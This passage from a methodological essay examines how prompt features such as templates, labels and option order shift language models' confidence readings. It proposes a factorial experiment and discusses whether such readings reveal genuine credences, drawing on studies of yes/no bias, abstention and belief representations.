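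### Crossed designs for moral choices

For years, researchers have used the probabilities of label words as an outcome. Zhao and others (2021) and Lu and others (2022) studied how these probabilities responded to changes in the demonstrations and label words, and Scherrer and others (2023) varied the question form and option order in a survey of models' moral beliefs. More recent work tests every combination of such features and shows why varying one at a time can mislead.

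Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, presented 20 moral dilemmas to ten commercial models in 23 configurations and collected 1.35 million replies. The outcome is how often a model endorses a course of action over repeated runs. This is neither a stated confidence nor a belief about a fact, but it is a matter of degree, and the design would work equally well for confidence.

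A model that approves of an action should say "yes" when asked whether it approves of the action and "no" when asked whether it opposes it. If it says "no" to both questions, it may prefer the word "no", the position of that option in the prompt, or rejecting whatever the prompt proposes. Crossing the two questions with the two orders of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of position from the other two. To separate the effect of the word from that of rejection, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and crossed the question, the order and which label meant acceptance or rejection.

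With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of −0.08, which was not significant, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is always the affirmative verdict, so the effects of the word and the verdict are confounded, and a bias against the word could cancel out a bias towards the verdict.

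Position effects also depended on the labels. Some models favoured the first option with one pair of labels and the last option with another. A study of option order that used only one set of labels could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for other labels.

Huang also fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds of endorsing a course of action are (*θ* ± *m*)/*s*, where *θ* is the language model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is the effect of the framing, and *s* determines how sharply the choice switches from one course to the other. For a given configuration, the framing changes the log-odds by the same amount on every dilemma, but a language model with a strong stance can still seem robust because its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

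Huang estimated *θ* by having the models rate each course of action on a numerical scale under 24 conditions. The conditions crossed the scale's range, its direction, the wording and whether the question was about acceptability or its opposite. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance in these ratings, depending on the configuration. The form of the question therefore had a modest effect on ratings, even in models whose yes-or-no choices depended heavily on it.

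### Order effects in log-odds

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) used a crossed design. Each prompt gave Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. One document served as the older source and the other as the newer one. Fitch varied both the order of the documents and which word each one recommended, giving four cells for each of 13 word pairs. The outcome was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words, which equals the log-odds of one against the other.

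Averaging the four cells, with a different pattern of signs for each effect, separates the model's preference for a word, the effect of the source's role and the effect of its position. Fitch repeated this with ten combinations of headings and sentences. The model favoured the first document on average in all ten, and for at least 10 of the 13 pairs in each. The direction was consistent across items and wordings, at least for this model and these pairs.

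The size of the order effect varied fivefold across wordings. If everything else were balanced, moving a document from second place to first would raise the probability of its word from 46% to 54% under one wording and from 29% to 71% under another. Testing both neutral headings and headings that described the source also revealed an interaction between wording features. Removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" strengthened the order effect under neutral headings but had no clear effect under headings that described the source.

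Both documents are fictional and neither word is correct, so these log-odds measure a preference rather than confidence in a true answer. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models that label tweets, collects stated confidence in six conditions. But it divides the variance in how often the models assign a label, and uses confidence only to predict which labels will change.

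### The missing experiment

None of these studies crosses template, labels, demonstration order and option order on questions with known answers and then divides up the variation in confidence. Someone may have published such a study elsewhere, and the token probabilities in *DOVE* would support part of the analysis. A new experiment could use the following features:

| Feature | Levels | Treated as |
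|---|---|---|
| Template | 30, from the published code of different research groups | A sample |
| Labels | A B C D; B C D A; 1 2 3 4; 2 3 4 1 | Fixed |
| Option order | 4 rotations, with the correct answer once in each place | Fixed |
| Demonstration order | 4 rotations of four solved examples, so that each comes last once | Fixed |

Starting some lists with B or 2 makes it possible to distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for a position. The correct answer should be in a different position in each of the four demonstrations, so that the analyst can code its position in the last one. To avoid relying on a single set of demonstrations, the experimenter could write five sets and use each for a fifth of the questions.

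This makes 30 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,920 prompts per question. With 500 four-option questions drawn at random from several levels of difficulty, the design requires 960,000 readings per model, slightly more than Weber and colleagues collected. The main outcome is the renormalised log-odds of the correct option at the position where the label belongs. The experimenter should also save the total probability on the four labels to detect templates that mainly change how the reply begins.

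Stated confidence needs a smaller crossed design because the model must write a reply for each reading. The experimenter could use 100 of the questions, all 30 templates, two levels of each remaining feature and three ways of asking for a percentage. Each request for a percentage should come after the answer, and the proposed answer to a question should be the same under every prompt. Otherwise the readings would be about different answers, or the analyst would have to drop prompts as Xia and colleagues did. Proposing a wrong answer for half the questions would show whether a prompt raises confidence specifically in correct answers or in all answers.

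Experiments on stated confidence also need repeated runs, to separate the highest-order interaction from variation between runs. Two runs per cell, or 144,000 replies, are enough here because the 72,000 cells together give a precise estimate of that variation. For token probabilities, the experimenter can repeat 1% of the prompts and needs no more repeats if the numbers are identical.

If this takes too many calls, it is better to use fewer templates than to give up the crossing. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* compared the two options using the same number of calls. For one judge, Gemma, testing prompts in both orders detected an increase in prompt effects 95.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for testing twice as many prompts in one order. For the other judge, Qwen, the two designs did about equally well. With 15 templates, however, the 95% interval for the variance among templates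 would run from 0.54 to 2.5 times the estimate, even with no other noise.

The analysis would fit a mixed model to the log-odds, with questions and templates as random features, and report:

1. **Signed effects.** For each fixed feature, the average change in log-odds, with an interval that allows for differences between questions and between templates. If the effect of option order had a standard deviation of 1.0 across questions, 500 questions would give a standard error of 0.045 from that source.
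2. **Variance within questions.** The shares for shared effects, question-specific effects and combinations of features, along with the standard deviation in log-odds.
3. **Other scales.** The same shares for probabilities and for right and wrong answers, calculated from the same readings. This would measure directly how far shares for accuracy differ from shares for confidence.
4. **New questions and templates.** Directions estimated from 400 questions and 24 templates, then tested on the remaining 100 questions and 6 templates.
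5. **Both readings.** The effect of each feature on token probability and on stated confidence, for the same questions and prompts. Stated confidence is easier to analyse in percentage points, which can handle answers of 0% and 100%.

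## From variance shares to credences

Suppose this experiment showed that option order accounted for 58% of the variance within questions, as in the twelve-cell example. One could correct for the order and average what remains, but calling the result the model's credence would need an argument. Keeling and Street (2024) explain why in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They take a credence to be a real mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. They think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, token probabilities may not reveal them. A token probability belongs to a word in a particular text, whereas a credence is about a proposition, such as that flashlights are the most useful item in a power failure.

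The simplest rule for getting a credence from token probabilities equates it with the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the proposition is true. But a model can also agree by writing "yes" or "absolutely", so a better rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so a third rule divides the affirmative total by the total for affirmations and denials, much as researchers renormalise the probabilities of option letters. Keeling and Street reject this rule too, because it ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a probability of 70% for "Yes" with one of 12% for "probably".

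Even with a perfect rule for combining tokens, the credence assigned to a model could still depend on how the question is worded. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and choosing either question would be arbitrary. A factorial design measures how much such differences matter, but this may not make the choice less arbitrary.

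### Correcting for shared shifts

The simplest argument treats the prompt as a measuring instrument with a known error:

1. Changing the option order gives the model no information about any question.
2. If the change shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question, the shift comes from the way of asking, not from the model's opinion on any of them.
3. An analyst can estimate this shift and subtract it.
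4. What remains is the model's credence.

People correct a kitchen scale this way if it adds 50 grams to everything. In the twelve-cell example, the average log-odds under T+O+ are 0.9 above the overall mean, so the analyst subtracts 0.9 from each reading in that column, and treats the other three columns in the same way. Converted back to probabilities, the readings for each item have these ranges:

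| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.77–0.96 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Item 2 | 0.43–0.91 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Item 3 | 0.40–0.55 | 0.33–0.67 |

The correction removes about two-thirds of the variance within items, but it makes item 3 worse. Option order hardly affected that item, so most of the correction adjusts for a shift that isn't there.

A more basic objection is that the design measures differences between prompts without showing which prompt is unbiased. If one scale reads 50 grams more than another for every object, either could be right. Subtracting from each reading its column's deviation from the overall mean treats the average of the four prompts as neutral, and gives item 2 a central value of 0.73. If T+O+ were unbiased, the analyst should instead adjust the other readings to match it, and the value would be 0.87, or 0.57 if T−O− were the unbiased prompt.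 The variance shares are the same in all three cases.

Symmetry gives a good reason to average over option orders. Suppose a question has two options and the model adds a fixed amount *b* to the log-odds of whichever comes first. An option with log-odds of *θ* apart from this preference will have *θ* + *b* in first place and *θ* − *b* in second, so the average is *θ*, whatever *b* is. With four options, averaging the log of the ratio between any two options' probabilities over the four rotations removes the preference in the same way. The average is therefore a principled choice if the model's preference is constant. Templates have no such symmetry, because nobody knows how to write a template whose bias is exactly opposite to that of "ANSWER -".

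Premise 2 can also fail. In their experiment on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues told models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model that believed this should have become less confident in the listed options on every question. Subtracting that shift would remove a reasonable response to misleading information. The analyst therefore has to establish that the prompts are equivalent before treating a shared shift as an error.

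The correction also cannot detect a bias that is the same under every prompt, such as general overconfidence, because that bias becomes part of the overall mean.

### Averaging over prompts

Averaging is meant to deal with whatever the correction leaves behind:

1. Each reading is the model's credence plus an error.
2. The errors average zero over the population of prompts.
3. The mean over many prompts is therefore close to the credence.

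The residuals in an analysis of variance average zero by construction, so their zero average is not evidence for premise 2, which is about distances from a credence that nobody has observed.

The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. Item 2 has mean log-odds of 1.0 (a probability of 0.73) when half of the prompts put the correct option first, but the mean would be 1.55 (a probability of 0.82) if three-quarters did. Adding thousands of prompts in the same proportions would make either figure more precise, but would not show which one is the credence.

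The choice of scale also matters. Averaging item 2's four probabilities directly gives 0.68 instead of 0.73. Neither method is clearly better, as a calculation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) helps to show. The entry discusses how to combine the opinions of a committee, but the calculation applies equally to prompts. Suppose a model treats two statements as independent under both of two prompts. It gives each statement a probability of 1/3 under the first prompt and 2/3 under the second, so the probability that both are true is 1/9 under the first and 4/9 under the second. Averaging the probabilities gives 1/2 for each statement and 5/18, or 0.28, for both together, whereas independence would require 0.25. The averaged probabilities therefore make the statements dependent, although they are independent under each prompt.

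Averaging log-odds causes a different problem, because the resulting credences are incoherent. The probability that both statements are true becomes 0.24, and the probability that only the first is true becomes 0.22. These should add up to the probability of the first statement, which is 0.50, but they add up to 0.46.

### Which prompts should count

Keeling and Street mention the possibility of estimating a credence from answers to differently worded questions, but they say using this method would require an independent reason to think it reveals the credence. That reason would have to explain why one population of prompts matters more than the others.

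Keeling and Street face a similar problem with the sampling temperature. The user chooses it, whereas a credence should be encoded in the model's weights. They suggest using the value from training, typically 1, because it isn't arbitrary. By analogy, an analyst could weight each type of prompt by how common it was in training. But training has more than one stage. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model first learns to predict text from the internet and then learns to write replies that people rate highly. These stages involve very different prompts. Keeling and Street also acknowledge that settling the temperature doesn't explain why the distribution of answers should reflect a credence, and settling the mix of prompts wouldn't explain this either.

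Another option is to average over the prompts that people send. A hospital that wants to know how confident a model will be in practice should average over its own prompts. This average is a useful forecast, but it describes the model and the hospital's forms together, so it would change if the hospital redesigned its forms, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

The analyst could also choose the mix of prompts that makes the averages most accurate. But a model might really have inaccurate credences, and this choice would partly rule out overconfidence by definition. Keeling and Street point out that researchers who want honest models distinguish measuring a model's confidence from getting well-calibrated numbers out of it. A model could produce such numbers by imitating a person with good judgment.

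Behaviour is the most promising basis because credences are supposed to explain it, and using it makes the averaging argument testable. An experimenter could measure a model's confidence under many prompts, then use a new prompt to give the model a choice that should depend on its confidence, such as whether to answer or abstain. If the mean over all the prompts predicts the choice better than the confidence measured under the most similar prompt does, the differences between prompts act like errors. If the single measurement predicts the choice better, those differences help guide the model's behaviour, and averaging discards them.

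Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison. They predicted GPT-4o's abstentions from a single confidence reading, taken before it was allowed to abstain, and from the share of 20 runs with reshuffled answer options in which it answered correctly. The single reading was a much better predictor, and the share of correct runs added little to it (*p* = 0.053). But that share measures accuracy, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. An average of the confidence readings might have been a better predictor.

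### When no single number fits

A large interaction between items and prompt features suggests that there may be no number to recover:

1. If a model has one precise credence in a proposition, its confidence under equivalent prompts should differ only through random error and shifts shared by all questions.
2. A large item-by-feature interaction that recurs is neither of these.
3. No single number for each proposition therefore explains the model's confidence.

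Item 2's unusually large order effect, which recurs under both templates, is an interaction of this kind. The analyst should first check that the interaction persists on another reasonable scale.

A defender of precise credences can reject premise 1, because the prompt might distort the measurement of confidence differently for each question. For example, a preference for the first option might have more influence when the options are long. The order effect would then vary between questions, even if the model had a precise credence about each. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares two reasons why people struggle to put a number on their confidence. Their credences might be like marbles, which have a precise mass even if the available scales are crude. Or they might be like clouds, whose mass is imprecise because they have no sharp boundaries, so a perfect instrument wouldn't help.

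This defence is reasonable if something predicts the distortion. If longer options go with larger order effects, the analyst can include length as a feature and correct for it. But if nothing predicts the distortions except the readings themselves, the explanation consists of one hidden number per question plus a separate adjustment for every prompt. Such an explanation would fit any readings, so the hidden number would explain nothing. The case against a single credence grows stronger each time a serious attempt to predict the interaction fails.

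Evidence from inside the model could also support a precise credence, if researchers found a quantity that stayed the same while the readings varied. Kumaran and colleagues examined Gemma 3 27B's internal activations just before it answered. A linear formula based on these activations explained up to 58% of the variance in token-based confidence and up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The two sets of predictions were largely independent, which suggests that the activations hold more than one quantity related to confidence. They used a single prompt format, so their results don't show whether any of those quantities would stay constant across equivalent prompts.

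### A set of credences, several credences or none

If no single number fits, the model may have an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common way to represent this with a set of probability functions, which work like a committee whose members each have precise opinions. If each prompt supplies one function, the probabilities for item 2 are 0.91, 0.52, 0.87 and 0.43.

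The set contains more information than the range for each proposition. The model's confidence is higher for item 1 than for item 2 under all four prompts, even though their ranges overlap (0.77–0.96 and 0.43–0.91). A crossed design preserves this ordering, but a nested one would give only the ranges, which might suggest that the model has no settled view about which answer is more certain.

The model could instead have different credences in different contexts, such as 0.91 under T+O+ and 0.43 under T−O−. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard language model starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so it has no opportunity to detect and resolve a conflict. They also allow that a model might track truth in a "piecemeal" way, without using one internal representation for every subject.

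However, if a change of punctuation is enough to create a new context, "credence" just means a single reading. A hyphen in the prompt has no bearing on how useful flashlights are in a power failure. To support the claim that the model has a separate credence in each context, researchers would need evidence that its opinions fit together within each one. For example, its confidence in a statement and in the statement's denial should add up to 100% under T+O+, and also under T−O−, even if the individual numbers differ between the two.

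Third, the model may have no credence in the proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to stay consistent when the proposition is rephrased, and they would stop attributing beliefs to models if nothing inside the models came close to meeting this standard and their others. But they treat coherence as a matter of degree and note that people aren't perfectly coherent either. A large interaction on one group of questions would therefore be a reason to doubt that the model has credences about those questions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has any.

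Betting behaviour could help distinguish between these conclusions. At even odds, an agent with a credence of 0.91 would bet on a proposition, and one with a credence of 0.43 would bet against it. An agent whose credence is a set running from 0.43 to 0.91 could reasonably refuse both bets. An experimenter could offer a model each side of the bet under several prompts. Refusing both sides every time would support a set of credences. Betting on the proposition under T+O+ and against it under T−O− would support different credences in different contexts. Choices with no stable relation to the readings would count against both conclusions.

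Herrmann and Levinstein warn that bets are a poor tool for studying language models, which can't receive a payment and may not care about one. A choice between answering and abstaining may be more informative, since models already make it in ordinary use.

### Whether the observed range is the right set

Like spread, the range of readings grows with the number of prompts. Suppose that item 2's log-odds vary normally across a large population of prompts, with the same mean and standard deviation as in its four cells (1.0 and 1.12). Converting the expected lowest and highest log-odds to probabilities gives:

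| Prompts tried | Range |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33–0.94 |
| 100 | 0.14–0.98 |
| 500 | 0.08–0.99 |

With enough prompts, the model would seem to have no opinion about item 2, even though the model has not changed. Using the middle 90% of the readings would avoid this problem, since that range stays close to 0.30–0.94 however many prompts there are. But there is no special reason to choose 90%, and the range still depends on the population of prompts.

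The exact endpoints matter less on Lyon's view. He argues that credences, like clouds, often have no exact boundaries, so they are no more like precise intervals than like precise numbers. He therefore treats sets of probabilities as imperfect models of credences. On this view, a range of 0.30 to 0.94 can be a useful summary even if nothing in the language model corresponds to either endpoint.

Sets can also come from sources other than prompts. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds one from several adapters, which are small groups of extra weights added to a fixed model. The adapters give lower and upper bounds for the probability of each answer, and the system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set could make another answer more probable. If the items in the example had two options each, applying this rule to the prompts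 would commit the model to the correct answer on item 1 but not on item 2. After the correction for shared shifts, it would also commit on item 2. A set built from adapters needn't match one built from prompts, because only the adapters change the model's weights.

In philosophy, an imprecise credence is often meant as a response to limited or ambiguous evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias. Someone might give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but they have much more evidence about the first coin. A set of credences can represent this difference by containing only 0.5 for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second.

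A researcher could describe each coin to a model under 30 templates and compare the spread in its confidence that the next toss will be heads. A much narrower spread for the well-tested coin would suggest that the variation between templates reflects how much evidence the model has. Equal spreads would suggest that it comes from the templates themselves. The evidence for both coins should point to 0.5, because probabilities near 0 or 1 have less room to vary. The model might also just copy the proportion of heads from the prompt, so the researcher should include cases where the evidence isn't a number it can repeat.

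### Stability is not enough

If confidence hardly changes between prompts, none of these difficulties arises, but that doesn't show that the model has a credence:

1. If stability were enough for a credence, every system with stable confidence would have credences.
2. A program that always prints "90%" has perfectly stable confidence.
3. The program has no credences. It gives 90% to "Paris is in France" and 90% to "Paris is not in France".
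4. Stability is therefore not enough.

Unlike this program, language models give different confidence to different questions, and their answers are usually right more often when their confidence is higher. But a simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that a system can do both without having an opinion about any answer. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One of their confidence estimators returned the chance of a correct answer to the question and ignored the answer it was supposed to judge.

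This estimator had an expected calibration error of only 0.01. It also separated right from wrong answers fairly well, giving a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. But it gave every answer to the same question the same confidence. In the ARC question, for example, it would assign the same number to the raincoats as to the flashlights. It therefore measured the difficulty of the question rather than a degree of belief in an answer.

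Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation inside a model:

- **Accuracy.** It should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability, and shouldn't change when a sentence is rephrased.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its output.

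All four are matters of degree, and meeting only one can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier classifier that identified true statements from a model's activations. It was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added statements containing "not". It had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

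A factorial design can test coherence by including each statement's denial. If the log-odds of a statement are 1.5, those of its denial should be −1.5. The program that always prints 90% fails this test because it gives both statements log-odds of 2.2. It can pass other tests, however. If two statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the program's answer of 0.9 is allowed. A convincing test of coherence therefore needs several kinds of related statements.

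The design can also test how confidence responds to evidence. According to the standard Bayesian rule, someone who learns *E* should change their credence in *X* to their previous credence in *X* given *E*. In log-odds, this means adding the natural logarithm of the probability of *E* if *X* is true divided by its probability if *X* is false. If this ratio is four, the log-odds should rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever the starting point.

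The experimenter can treat this evidence as another prompt feature, with "present" and "absent" as its levels. Ideally, the evidence would have a main effect of 1.39 and no interaction with the template or option order. A model could pass this test even if its confidence varied a great deal between templates, which would suggest that it handles evidence consistently from a starting point that depends on the template. A model whose confidence never moved would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein are cautious about requiring beliefs to follow particular rules for change over time, since philosophers disagree more about such rules than about coherence at a single time.

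### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is the most direct evidence that confidence guides a model's behaviour. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, measured its confidence, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. According to a fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Raising confidence by 10 points lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

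A correlation like this could arise because something else affects both confidence and abstention. The researchers therefore intervened directly in Gemma 3 27B:

1. They selected 25 questions on which the model was much more confident in its best option than in abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged its internal activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other.
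3. They added or subtracted a scaled version of this difference while the model answered 500 other questions.

The model abstained on 28.2% of questions when the researchers left the activations alone, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the intervention mainly changed how often the model answered.

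This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't establish that the researchers altered the model's credence in its answers. They selected the questions using a gap that included the model's confidence in abstaining, so the intervention may have changed a general willingness to answer. They also calculated that a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options explained 67% of the effect. But the model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability, and the explanation therefore overlaps with the outcome. Deriving the intervention from prompts with no option to abstain would better test whether confidence in the answer itself drives the decision.

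The results also make it harder to identify a single credence. Token-based and stated confidence are only weakly correlated, and each helped to predict abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after the researchers accounted for the other. If guiding behaviour is what makes a measure reflect a credence, each of these measures captures only part of that credence.

How much a model's confidence influences its behaviour can depend on the prompt. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that made it abstain every time. Choosing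 that paraphrase was a sensible way to study how the model applies a threshold, but a model that acts on its confidence under 13 paraphrases and much less under the other seven only partly meets the standard of use.

### From many questions to one

Different patterns of variation within questions support different conclusions:

| Main source of variation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
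|---|---|---|
| Shared shifts | Correcting for the prompt will make readings agree better on most questions | Which prompt is unbiased |
| Differences between identical runs | The mean over runs describes the model's confidence under that prompt | Whether other prompts give the same mean |
| Effects specific to one combination of item and prompt | The mean over many prompts is a good forecast for new prompts of the same kind | Whether that kind of prompt has any special claim to reveal a credence |
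| Recurring item-by-feature interactions | One number per question can't explain the readings, unless something else predicts the interactions | Whether the model has a set of credences, several credences or none |
| Very little variation | The readings pass one test for a credence | Coherence, response to evidence and use |

These conclusions apply to a collection of questions, and a particular question can differ greatly from the collection. In the twelve-cell example, item 2 contributes 67% of the variance within items and item 3 only 3%. The pooled shares mostly describe item 2, so they are a poor guide to whether the model has a stable opinion about item 3.

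In a large collection, a few unstable questions can also go unnoticed. Suppose that a model gives exactly the same confidence under every prompt for 490 of 500 questions. On each of the other ten, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 under half of the prompts and 0.05 under the other half. If the questions' average log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the prompt accounts for only about 4% of the total variance. Someone who relied on that figure would conclude that the model's confidence was stable and be badly wrong about those ten questions. Mistral-123B's all-or-nothing stated confidence about the symbol Ti is a real example.

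The opposite mistake is also possible. Even if the prompt accounts for a large share of the variance over the whole collection, the model may give one proposition nearly the same confidence every time, and that proposition may also pass the tests of coherence and use.

The proposed experiment would provide 1,920 token-probability readings for each question, enough to estimate the effect of option order and the spread across templates for that question without using data from the other 499. To judge whether the model has a credence in one proposition, an analyst should start with the readings for that proposition and add matching readings for its denial.
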